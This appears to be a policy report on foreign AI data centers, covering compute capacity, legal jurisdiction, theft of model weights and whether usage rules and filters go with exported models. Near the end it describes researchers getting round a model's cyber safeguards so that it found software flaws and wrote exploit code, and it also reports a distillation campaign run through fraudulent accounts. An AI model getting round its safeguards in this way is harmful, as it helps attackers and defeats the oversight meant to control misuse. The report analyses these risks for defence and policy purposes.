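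Two 100-megawatt buildings are well advanced. An executive at Khazna Data Centers, which is building them, said in August that both had walls and roofs, that crews were installing equipment, and that customers would get the capacity this year (Khaleej Times, *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict*, 2026). The UAE's ambassador in Washington said in May that a first batch of advanced chips was in the country (Khaleej Times, *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE*, 2026). There is less independent evidence. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* still showed no operating capacity in mid-November. It projected 200 megawatts for December, but its latest satellite image was a year old.

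Some of the electricity is funded. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) describes a $6.1 billion solar and battery project that should supply one gigawatt around the clock from 2027, and a $980 million one-gigawatt gas plant for data centers. This funding does not cover chips. *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says* (Cabral, 2026) reports that in January the UAE's AI minister put the cost of the five-gigawatt Stargate UAE campus at more than $30 billion. Epoch AI, however, expects the first gigawatt alone to cost $37.9 billion, so the minister's figure either leaves out most of the chips or covers only a fraction of the plan.

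The government is turning the campus into a dispersed network because of the war with Iran, according to six people familiar with the plan cited in *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. G42, however, says work is going as planned. The National reports that the new design includes underground facilities and air defenses, and notes that splitting the chips between sites can slow large training runs. If the change goes ahead, the later gigawatts may be better suited to running models than to training them.

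Chip licences may limit the site before electricity does. Epoch AI reads the reported export agreements as allowing G42, Oracle or both to acquire about 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year.

### What one gigawatt could train

The number of chips comes first. TrendForce, a market research firm, estimates that a server with 72 of Nvidia's GB300 chips draws about 140 kilowatts, according to The Times of Israel's *Stargate UAE AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026*. One gigawatt is a million kilowatts, so:

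1,000,000 kW ÷ 140 kW × 72 ≈ 514,000 chips

At 100,000 chips a year, G42 and Oracle would need about five years to fill the site.

The next input is speed. Epoch AI's figures for the first 200 megawatts imply about 5 quadrillion operations a second per chip in an 8-bit format. (Tom's Hardware's 10 quadrillion for the B300 assumes a shortcut that skips half the calculations, which training rarely uses.) Chips in a training run also spend much of their time waiting for data from one another. Developers seldom publish how much of the peak speed they achieve, so the 30 percent used here is an assumption. A day has 86,400 seconds:

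514,000 × 5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.30 × 86,400 ≈ 6.7 × 10²⁵ operations a day

According to Epoch AI, Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model, had the largest training run with a known estimate, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The one-gigawatt site could perform that many operations in about seven and a half days. The first two buildings alone would take about 39 days.

| Change to the example | Days to match Grok 4 |
|---|---|
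| 40 percent of peak speed | 6 |
| 20 percent of peak speed | 11 |
| One gigawatt must also power the cooling | 9 to 11 |
| Newer chips, as Epoch AI projects for January 2028 | 5 |

With any of these changes, a finished Stargate UAE could still repeat the largest known training run of 2025 within two weeks. But it might not be able to host the largest run of its own time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* calculated in late 2025 that, if trends continued, the largest run two years later could use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Stargate UAE would have about 2 million in January 2028.

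### Four legal hooks

A legal hook is a fact that gives a government grounds to regulate a company or a model. For a model trained abroad, the hook might be the origin of the chips, the developer's home country, the market where the developer sells the model, or the location of the data center.

Washington can claim authority over all the sites in the table because they use or will use Nvidia chips. The November rule on remote access extends that claim to some uses of the chips after delivery. But in the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists only harms that a foreign adversary might cause with AI, such as better weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation. A Canadian or Emirati laboratory could train a model with no safety testing and still comply with the rule. BIS could require testing in an individual licence, but outsiders would probably not know about it.

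Laws based on a developer's home jurisdiction still apply when it trains models abroad. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, wherever the chips are. On the assumptions above, the first two Abu Dhabi buildings could perform that many operations in about eight days. The largest developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state. The law mainly requires disclosure, so a developer does not need the state's permission to start a training run. New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws.

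The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that a one-gigawatt site would reach in under four hours. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover, and it can order a model off the market. The law does not cover a model that its developer never offers in the EU, however capable it is. For example, it would not cover a model trained in Abu Dhabi purely for the Emirati government.

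Host governments have the most direct power, since they can send inspectors without anyone's permission and cut off the electricity. They also have a strong commercial reason to regulate lightly. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that speed of construction matters more to investors than power prices or taxes. In their model, even a three-month delay costs a 100-megawatt American data center about $178 million over its lifetime. If a safety review delayed a site in Malaysia for that long, the next investor might choose Indonesia. In the UAE, state-backed companies plan the power supply and much of the demand for it. G42 is also state-backed, so an Emirati safety regulator would be supervising its own government's investment.

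### Three laboratories abroad

| | OpenAI trains in Abu Dhabi | An Emirati laboratory trains there | ByteDance rents chips in Johor |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export law | Controls the chips | Controls the chips and future deliveries | Operator needs a BIS licence above about 750 H100s |
| Developer's home law | California | UAE | China |
| EU AI Act | If OpenAI offers the model in the EU | If the laboratory offers it in the EU | If ByteDance offers it in the EU |
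| Host law | UAE | UAE | Malaysia |

If OpenAI trained a model in Abu Dhabi, Californian and European rules would still apply, as they do to a model trained in Texas, because the company has its headquarters in San Francisco and sells in Europe. Enforcement would be harder, however. American officials could not enter the data center without Emirati consent, and California's whistleblower protection covers the developer's employees but not technicians who work for the Emirati company G42. The model's weights would also be exposed to theft there.

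An Emirati laboratory would face fewer rules. The UAE has already produced the Jais and K2 Think models. Neither is near the frontier, but a laboratory with access to 100,000 GB300s could train a much larger model. Cabral reports that the country's AI minister told a technology conference in Abu Dhabi that the UAE wants to help other governments with their own AI. If the laboratory sold a new model only to governments in Africa and Asia, the EU's law would not apply, and California's probably would not either. Washington would have to rely on its leverage over future chip deliveries. The slow delivery schedule would help, because BIS could ask for safety tests before each new batch if it were willing to risk the sale.

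Chinese companies are already in Johor. Nikkei Asia's *Malaysia's data center boom* names Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, among the companies there, and the business site BeBeez reports that DayOne has worked with the American company Oracle to serve ByteDance in Malaysia. Neither report links ByteDance to the Nusajaya site, and Epoch AI lists the owner of the site's chips as unknown.

If BIS grants a licence for such a rental, ByteDance can train there, and American law would not require it to test the model. ByteDance may train in China instead if BIS refuses, and American officials would see even less of that work. Chinese law may not require testing either, because China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public in mainland China. A model trained in Johor for Brazilian users could fall outside them. The EU has more influence over ByteDance than over a smaller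 Chinese developer, because the Commission can fine TikTok's European business.

### Would a slowdown apply to these sites?

An agreement among American laboratories to stop training models above a certain size would cover OpenAI's training in Abu Dhabi if it applied to each company's training worldwide. But G42 probably owns the chips that OpenAI uses there. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a new 100-megawatt data center with Blackwell chips earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity, so the first two buildings could earn close to $400 million a month. If OpenAI stopped paying, G42 would have a strong reason to rent the buildings to a laboratory that had not joined the agreement. To prevent this, OpenAI could keep paying and use the chips to run existing models, or its contract could forbid G42 from accepting another tenant for large training runs.

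A slowdown agreed by the United States and China could bind American and Chinese companies abroad through their home laws, but it would not bind an Emirati laboratory unless the UAE joined. The United States could stop chip exports, but chips already installed would keep working, and 200 megawatts of them could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in less than six weeks.

Governments would also need to check how the sites were being used. Very large data centers are fairly easy to find because their cooling equipment is hard to hide from satellites, as Epoch AI explains. But satellite images do not show whether the chips are training a new model or running an old one. To find out, inspectors would need frequent access to the operator's usage records. If they visited every three months, a one-gigawatt site could complete a dozen training runs the size of Grok 4's between visits. The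 planned dispersal in the UAE would add more sites to monitor. A limit on the size of each site would also miss a run spread across several, so the limit would have to apply to the developer's total across all sites.

### The case for hosting by allies

Supporters of foreign data centers reply that the world will build this capacity anyway, so it is better to have it in friendly countries, where American companies and officials can see some of what happens. IFP makes a version of this argument for American-run cloud services. Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies to pool their energy, capital and supply chains, and adopt common standards for transparency and incident reporting. They fear that authoritarian governments are more likely to hide failures, which would raise the risk of a catastrophic accident.

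That fear is a better argument for Finland or Canada than for Abu Dhabi. The UAE is not a democracy, and the paper presents the Gulf states as competitors for the same investment. In the paper's model, the United States and the UAE are the most attractive locations, but a one-year delay in the United States would put it behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. A developer that can't get electricity quickly enough at home therefore has several alternatives, and the US government could encourage it to choose one with stronger oversight.

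The claim that someone else would supply the capacity is also weak at this scale. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing capacity. Few Chinese chips are available for export, so an Emirati government that lost its American supply would probably have far less compute. This could change if Chinese production grows.

Oversight also has to be negotiated, even when the host country is friendly. IFP points out that the US government spent a year of intensive, high-level work on its AI agreements with the UAE and could not repeat that effort across dozens of markets. Common standards, such as those Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose, would save some of that work.

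The argument for staying involved is stronger once a site exists. If OpenAI gave up the first two buildings in Abu Dhabi, G42 would still have room and power for about 100,000 chips, and its next tenant might be a laboratory that neither California's law nor the EU's covers.

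## Theft of model weights from foreign data centers

If OpenAI serves users from the new data centers in Abu Dhabi, it has to keep a copy of its model's weights there. A thief who copied the weights could run the model elsewhere without OpenAI's filters and monitoring, and OpenAI could not shut it down.

Stealing a model costs far less than building one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent for about 750 words. A thief would also need to know the model's internal design, but RAND considers the design harder to keep secret than the weights.

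### RAND's five security levels

RAND's report gave companies and governments a common vocabulary for this problem. Its researchers interviewed about 30 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from software exploits and bribery to the military seizure of a building. They sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources and defined, for each class, a security level (SL) that would probably stop it.

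| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access logs, basic encryption |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Guarded buildings, weights kept only on servers |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Very limited access to weights, software that makes copying difficult |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in their routine operations | Confidential computing, limits on outgoing data built into hardware |
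| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Weights stored on a completely isolated network |

A company has to meet the security standard on every route an attacker might take. Excellent encryption does not help if an engineer has left an unprotected backup of the weights on another server.

RAND based its five security levels on expert judgment rather than measured rates of successful theft. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but were deeply divided about SL4 and SL5. Some thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

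### How well laboratories guard their weights

Laboratories do not publish their RAND level, so outsiders have to estimate it. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, guessed that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter article, puts them at roughly SL3. If either estimate is right, a determined foreign intelligence service could probably steal a frontier model from its developer's own systems.

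Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that the industry adopt security roughly in line with SL4 for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to design new biological or chemical weapons, or that could automate AI research. Anthropic itself promises only to maintain or improve its current protections, called ASL-3, and to pursue research on stronger security. It says it cannot commit to the recommendations on its own, because careful developers would fall behind careless ones. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that an earlier version of the policy promised a pause if the company could not put the required protections in place.

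Google DeepMind also recommends levels between SL2 and SL4, depending on what a model can do. The newsletter AI Lab Watch objects that these are only recommendations and that nobody outside the company can enforce them.

Anthropic's reasoning resembles the earlier example of two American sellers who each drop conditions for fear of losing an order. But the laboratories are competing to build the best model, so the pressure on security would exist even if none of them exported anything.

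Better models also help attackers. *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that the cyber skills of the newest systems may already rival those of some of the most sophisticated hacking groups. A criminal gang with such a model could attempt attacks that RAND expected only from states, so a laboratory would be less protected even if its defenses stayed the same. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report, concern about cyberattacks was the largest cause of changes in that report, including changes to weight security.

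### What a foreign site adds

Storing model weights in a foreign data center most obviously adds the risk of theft through physical access. The host country's police and soldiers can enter the building, and whoever controls the site can handle the servers for years. The site also needs local guards, electricians and technicians. A foreign developer knows less about these people than about its staff at home, and the host's security services can put pressure on them or their families.

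The host government can also use its courts. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that governments may have lawful powers to make companies disclose data or change how they operate. Even close allies may have such powers, and their laws and intelligence services do not always serve American interests.

Supply chains are another weak point. At SL3, RAND recommends that a company check its whole supply chain, including its air conditioners. A data center abroad often depends on local firms for cooling and power equipment, and those firms may buy from suppliers the developer would not have chosen.

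Spies from a third country may find it easier to work in the host country than in the United States. The Cipher Brief reports fears in Washington that China could gain "backdoor" access to American technology through the Gulf states.

These risks are smaller if the host government is a reliable partner. If a Chinese agent tried to bribe a technician at an American data center in Norway, the developer could expect the Norwegian police to help. In a country whose own government might want the weights, the officials investigating a theft could be working for the people who ordered it. RAND's analysis mostly assumes that a foreign state is trying to get in secretly, but it notes that weights are much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a record of using state power against targets within their own borders.

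Washington treats the UAE as a major defense partner and a trusted destination for exports, yet American officials have also worried about the Chinese suppliers of G42, an Emirati AI company. The Emirati government has a strong reason not to steal model weights, since it wants regular deliveries of American chips for years. But that deters theft only if the exporter would find out, and according to RAND, most intrusions by advanced hackers go undiscovered for years.

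### Training sites and serving sites

A site that only runs finished models is easier to protect than one that trains them, because its software can stay fixed for months and hardly anyone needs access to the weights. During training, engineers constantly change the code and move unfinished versions of the model around.

Training also exposes the developer's methods. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that research knowledge is spread across code, documents and people's memories, and that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of it. A rival that learns how the developer trains its models can use that knowledge on the next generation, even after a stolen model would be outdated.

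The models at a research site can also be more dangerous. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes versions that laboratories keep for internal testing, including some without safeguards and some trained to bring out dangerous abilities. A thief who stole one of these would not need to stop it from refusing harmful requests.

A developer can therefore avoid much of the danger by training at home and sending only finished models abroad. This also makes economic sense. Brookings notes that models respond faster when they run close to their users, while training can happen almost anywhere. But each serving site needs its own copy of the weights, so a company with one training campus and 20 foreign serving sites has 20 more places to guard.

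RAND now thinks a data center that serves models could reach SL5, the highest security level. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes SL5 sites that companies could build with existing technology, using links that carry data in only one direction. These sites would have limited connections, fixed software and strict limits on who may enter, so RAND recommends them mainly for national security and emergency response, and they would not suit a popular chatbot. A foreign government might also refuse to host a building that its own inspectors could not freely enter. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first version of a standard for reaching SL5.

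### Encrypting a model while it runs

Ordinary encryption stops protecting weights once a computer decrypts them for use, and confidential computing closes that gap. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how a developer can run a model on someone else's servers without revealing the weights:

1. The developer sends the weights to the data center in encrypted form.
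2. The server's hardware checks which software it has loaded and signs a statement saying so.
3. A separate service compares the statement with the software the developer approved. If they match, it releases the decryption key.
4. The hardware decrypts the weights inside a protected area of memory that even the server's operating system cannot read.

Confidential computing is a good defense against legal compulsion, because a local operator cannot hand over weights it cannot read. CNAS found at least two American cloud companies already offering it in countries including Brazil, India and South Africa, mainly to protect the customer's data. Protecting the developer's weights requires a separate design. IFP gives the example of a Google product that runs a model on the customer's premises while limiting the customer's access to the weights. An article in War on the Rocks proposes making protected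 hardware for weights a standard term of Gulf deals and withdrawing benefits from a partner that breaks the rules.

The protection depends on the approved software not leaking the weights by mistake, and on the key that signs the hardware's statements staying secret. Anyone who extracted that key could forge a statement and obtain the decryption key. Large models also run on many chips at once, and the Pattern Labs and Anthropic paper does not cover the connections between those chips. It does not cover training either.

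Model weights are hardest to protect when the host government is hostile. Confidential computing works well against a dishonest administrator who attacks through software, but a government that holds the servers can open them up and study them. RAND therefore says a site can reach SL4 only if its hardware also resists physical attack. In mid-2024, RAND judged the technology promising but not yet ready for ordinary commercial use.

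### Slowing down a theft

Frontier models are very large files, so a developer can make theft slow by limiting how fast data can leave the building. Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte, which is a million megabytes, and the site's outgoing link carries at most one megabyte a second:

1,000,000 MB ÷ 1 MB per second = 1,000,000 seconds ≈ 11.6 days

A thief would have to use the whole link for that time, which would block every answer to customers and be easy to notice. A model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take twice as long.

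The cap also limits the site's business. A 500-word answer is about 3,000 bytes, so one megabyte a second carries about 330 answers a second. A site that sends 10,000 such answers a second needs 30 megabytes a second, and at that rate a thief could copy out a terabyte in a little over nine hours. Images and video need far more bandwidth. This may be why RAND's experts disagreed so much about such limits. Some called them extremely useful, while others said they would either fail or badly disrupt normal use.

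RAND wants hardware to enforce the cap on outgoing data, because an attacker who takes over the site's computers could change a limit set in software. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, Anthropic limits outgoing data but enforces the limits in its network, not in dedicated hardware. No cap can stop someone from carrying a storage device out of the building, so the site still needs guards and searches.

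It also needs trustworthy staff. RAND's measures include monitoring employees' backgrounds, occasionally testing their integrity and requiring several people to approve sensitive actions. Some of its experts wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, while others thought that impractical.

An American operator can choose these people and decide who enters the server room, which is a security argument for exporting cloud services instead of chips. If the developer also controls the decryption keys, it can stop releasing them when soldiers arrive, but a copy of the weights that someone had already made would still work.

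The Institute for Progress proposes requiring data centers in risky destinations to meet the US government's FedRAMP High standard for cloud services, which RAND also includes in its Security Level 4. Since the Bureau of Industry and Security repealed its export control on model weights, no general export rule requires comparable security.

### The drone strikes in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three of Amazon's data centers. Amazon said that drones "directly struck" two sites in the UAE and that one landed near a third in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026). The strikes damaged the buildings and interrupted their power, and water from the fire suppression systems caused further damage. According to the Uptime Institute, which studies data center reliability, this was the first confirmed military attack on a very large cloud provider (Tom's Hardware, *Iranian drone strikes hit three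 AWS data centers in the UAE*).

According to Brookings, Iranian state media said the Revolutionary Guards chose the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence work. If so, a data center's American customers can make it a target, and neither its owner nor the host government can change that by improving physical security.

There is no sign that anyone stole weights during the attacks. A drone strike destroys equipment or cuts off service, but it does not give the attacker a model. Brookings points out that a host government cannot guarantee a site's physical safety in an agreement. Even if the UAE promises to screen tenants and guard the site, it cannot promise that Iran will not attack.

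The remedies for the two risks also conflict, because a company should keep copies of its model at several distant sites to survive a strike but as few copies as possible to prevent theft. The reported plan to spread the Abu Dhabi campus over several locations would make it harder to destroy, but guards would have more places to protect.

### How much worse is it than storing weights at home?

No theft of frontier weights from a foreign partner's data center appears to be publicly known. Brookings makes a detailed case for worrying about such sites but mentions no such theft. RAND gives two examples of leaked models, one from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024, and describes neither as a theft from a partner's site. However, few foreign sites have held frontier models for long, and many of RAND's government experts said the public never hears about most attacks by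 the strongest states. The lack of a known case is therefore only weak evidence that foreign sites are safe.

Critics of the focus on foreign sites can point to security failures in the United States. A hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023. In April 2026, unauthorized users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through a contractor's access on the day its restricted release began. Using the model is less serious than stealing its weights, but this breach did not involve a foreign data center.

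These cases are a good reason to improve security at home first, but foreign sites still pose a risk because a thief needs only one successful route. Jang's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* makes the same point about chips and data centers, where the least secure one limits the security of all the others.

Suppose a laboratory has a 10 percent chance of losing its weights at home in a given year, and each of three foreign sites independently adds a 3 percent chance. The total risk is about 18 percent. If the laboratory cuts the risk at home to 1 percent, the total is still almost 10 percent, and nearly all of it comes from abroad. These percentages are invented, but with other numbers too, foreign sites would account for a larger share of the risk as security at home improves. A laboratory that moves to SL4 in California therefore gains much less if it leaves its foreign sites at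 SL3.

### Cheaper ways to get a capable model

A rival may not need the weights, because it can send a model a very large number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. Anyone who can open enough accounts can try this from anywhere, without spies or physical access to a data center. RAND includes distillation in its list of attacks, and Anthropic's August 2026 report describes changes to the company's defenses against it.

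For a company that wants a cheap commercial product, distillation may be more attractive than stealing the weights. But it produces only an imitation, and the copier still has to pay for training. The developer can also limit the number of questions per account and close suspicious accounts. It can keep the most dangerous knowledge out of the copy, because a model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon gives the copier no explanation to learn from. Stolen weights provide all of the model's abilities, including those its filters normally block. Someone who wants a blocked ability therefore has a much stronger reason to steal the weights than someone who wants a good coding assistant.

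Others object that a thief gains little by stealing weights instead of waiting, because open-weight models catch up with the best closed ones within months. This objection holds for older models.

For the newest models, a few months can matter a lot. *Closing the AI Security Gap* says the time from discovering a software flaw to confirming a way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. An attacker with a stolen model that was better at exploiting flaws than any model available to defenders might do serious damage before an open model caught up. Companies and governments also use those months to fix the flaws a new model reveals.

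A developer could reduce the danger by sending abroad only models that are little better than open-weight ones. A theft would then do little damage, and the foreign site would not need SL4 security. But a Brazilian bank or an Emirati ministry would have less reason to pay for such a model when it could download one almost as good. An American exporter that held back its best model would therefore lose some of the leverage it needs to ask for security conditions.

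## Whether usage rules and safeguards travel with the model

A foreign buyer can get a model without all the protections that make it hard to misuse. The spread argument depends on this, since it claims that safeguards are weaker when capability reaches other countries. Whether that happens in a particular sale depends on where each protection is implemented.

A usage policy is a contract in which the developer sets out who may use its model, where and for what. It does not change what the model can do. Anthropic, for example, has said it will not allow customers to use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A customer that ignored this would be breaching the agreement, but the agreement itself would not technically prevent the use.

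Trained behavior, such as refusing to explain how to build a weapon, is stored in the weights, so every copy has it until somebody trains that copy further.

Filters and monitoring run on the servers around the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how they work for Claude Fable 5, which the company released to the public in June 2026. Smaller AI systems called classifiers block requests and answers that could help a cyberattack. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests as well, so that a user who gets slightly past the filter usually reaches only harmless material. To check past use for patterns of misuse, Anthropic also keeps customers' data for 30 days, which it admits is a drawback with customers.

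Anthropic also released the model underlying Fable 5 under the name Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, to a few vetted organizations that defend software against attack. Fable 5, which is available to the general public, differs from Mythos 5 only in its safeguards. Many of these run outside the weights, so someone who copied Fable 5's weights would probably have something close to Mythos 5.

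### Four ways to deliver a model

| Delivery | Usage policy | Trained behavior | Filters and monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | The developer can close an account | Stays as the developer made it | The developer runs them |
| Cloud reseller | The developer and the cloud company share enforcement | Stays, unless the service lets customers retrain the model | Depends on who manages the service |
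| Installation on the customer's premises | Binding, but the developer sees little | Stays if the customer cannot alter the weights | Work only if the customer keeps them running |
| Open weights | A licence, if the developer attached one | Stays until someone retrains the model | None, unless whoever hosts the model adds them |

Safeguards vary most among cloud resellers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a later version of the model as available on the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Google's customers can choose between a service that Anthropic manages and one that Google manages, while Microsoft offers one that Anthropic hosts. When Google manages the service, Anthropic relies on Google to notice a suspicious customer and act. The company monitoring a Brazilian bank's account would therefore depend on which of Google's two services the bank chose, even though the model would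 be the same.

When a model runs on a customer's own servers, the developer may be unable to monitor its use. In May 2025 Microsoft, answering questions about its work for Israel's military, said it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers. A developer can package filters with the model, but they soon become outdated. When Anthropic learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, it trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases, and every user had it within three weeks. A ministry running the model on a machine with no outside connection would have kept the old classifier until a technician brought the new one.

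Open-weight models come with the fewest usage rules and safeguards. DeepSeek published its R1 model under the MIT licence, a standard software licence that sets no limits on use. Meta's usage policy for its Llama models forbids military uses, but in November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some from the People's Liberation Army's main research academy, had adapted a Llama model for military intelligence work. Meta replied that this use was unauthorized, but it could not take the model back and had little prospect of suing the Chinese army.

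### Enforcing a usage policy abroad

Anthropic had never offered its models in China, but Chinese companies could sign up through subsidiaries elsewhere. It ended this in September 2025 with *Updating Restrictions of Sales to Unsupported Regions*, which bars any company more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in places Anthropic does not serve. The new terms excluded Alibaba's Singaporean subsidiary Apex, which could still lawfully rent American chips in Southeast Asia at the time. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the change would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

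The ban only stops customers who are honest about their ownership or whom Anthropic catches. In February 2026 the company said three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models, so they could train their own models on the answers. Closing the accounts could not take back the answers the developers had already collected.

A case involving Microsoft shows how much enforcement depends on outside evidence. In August 2025 The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's European data centers. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. An earlier review had found no evidence that customers were using its technology to harm people in Gaza. After the report, Microsoft checked its own billing and usage records, which it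 could do without opening the customer's files, and found support for parts of the story. In September it cut the unit off from certain storage and AI services.

Microsoft could therefore have acted earlier, but it needed journalists to tell it what to look for. The Guardian also reported that the unit had moved the data out within days of the first article and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud. Microsoft could not stop the surveillance by withdrawing its own service if a competitor would host the data.

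Developers also make exceptions for governments. Since 2024 Anthropic has let selected agencies use its models for lawful foreign intelligence analysis, which its ordinary policy would restrict, while keeping its bans on disinformation campaigns and weapons design. Meta opened Llama to American national security agencies days after the Reuters report about China. Such an exception need not change the weights or the filters, so an outsider who reads only the public policy cannot tell what a given ministry may do.

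Some governments want no limits on how they use AI models. When Anthropic would not drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, President Trump told federal agencies to stop working with it, and the Pentagon labeled it a "supply chain risk", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*. Anthropic sued. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that a national security directive in June 2026 told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that restrict government use. A developer that accepts such terms from the US government will find it harder to refuse them to a defense ministry in Abu Dhabi or Brasília.

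### The June 2026 directive on Anthropic's models

The US government has also used export law to decide who may use a model. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* says the letter required a licence before Anthropic exported, re-exported or transferred either model, or gave any foreign person access. Foreign persons included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees.

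The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in. It therefore disabled both models for everyone by midnight, although the letter did not tell it to cut off Americans. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

The order lasted 18 days:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence for foreign access; Anthropic suspends both models worldwide |
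| 26 June | Commerce exempts certain "trusted partners" for Mythos 5 only; about 100 American organizations regain access |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the order on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to the public worldwide through Anthropic's own services; cloud resellers follow later |

The trigger was that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's filters, getting it to identify software flaws that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic says that less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but it also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)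 tested the safeguards before and after the fix and agreed they were extraordinarily strong.

### What foreign customers lost

The commercial loss was probably small. IO+'s *Are we really going to miss Mythos and Fable?* (2026) points out that the models had only just appeared, so hardly any European company could have built its business on them. Companies whose software switched automatically to the newest model were likely disrupted most. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that such systems could fail even if all their users were American.

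Foreign security teams lost more than American ones, because the exemption of 26 June went only to American organizations. After weeks of negotiation, Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, but the EU lost it within days. On 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 for its international partners, and Chatham House could only presume that the EU would get it back. Antena 3's *Politicienii europeni, după blocarea accesului la Anthropic* quotes the British member of parliament Al Carns as saying that British researchers had been studying "the most advanced AI model on the planet", that companies had been testing it and that hospitals had been running pilots. Chatham House argues that shutting out foreign AI safety institutes also weakens the shared evidence that governments would need in a crisis.

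The order was so broad that it hurt American security too. The National Security Agency was using Mythos 5 and was among those affected, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026).

### Was access an export?

Commerce relied on two legal grounds. One was a 2018 power to control emerging technologies, which it had never used before, according to an export control expert cited by the Miami Herald. The other was a rule against supplying military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia, which is an odd basis for barring civilians in France. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce regularly sends companies confidential letters of this type, but usually about sales to specific customers.

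It is also doubtful that getting an answer from a model counts as receiving an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the user never sees the model's weights or code, and that BIS said in 2016 that potential access to a technology did not count as releasing it. Commerce could answer that a rival can train an imitation on the replies, but American rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as releasing its source code, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct some of it. Lawfare also reads the House's passage of the Remote Access Security Act in January as a sign that existing law did not cover such access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, a week before Commerce lifted the order.

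The government's treatment of models has since become less consistent. In June it required a licence for a foreigner to receive even one answer from Fable 5, but since November, as Holland & Knight noted, it has had no control specific to the weights.

### What the directive achieved

R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, which software lacks. This is right for open weights, but a hosted model has a chokepoint in the developer's servers. Anthropic shut off access worldwide in less than seven hours.

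The directive also produced some safety gains. Anthropic built the stronger classifier, which benefits foreign users as much as Americans, though it now blocks harmless coding requests more often and passes them to an older model. The company promised to give government evaluators earlier access to its most capable models and to report serious bypasses quickly. It is also working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for judging the severity of bypasses.

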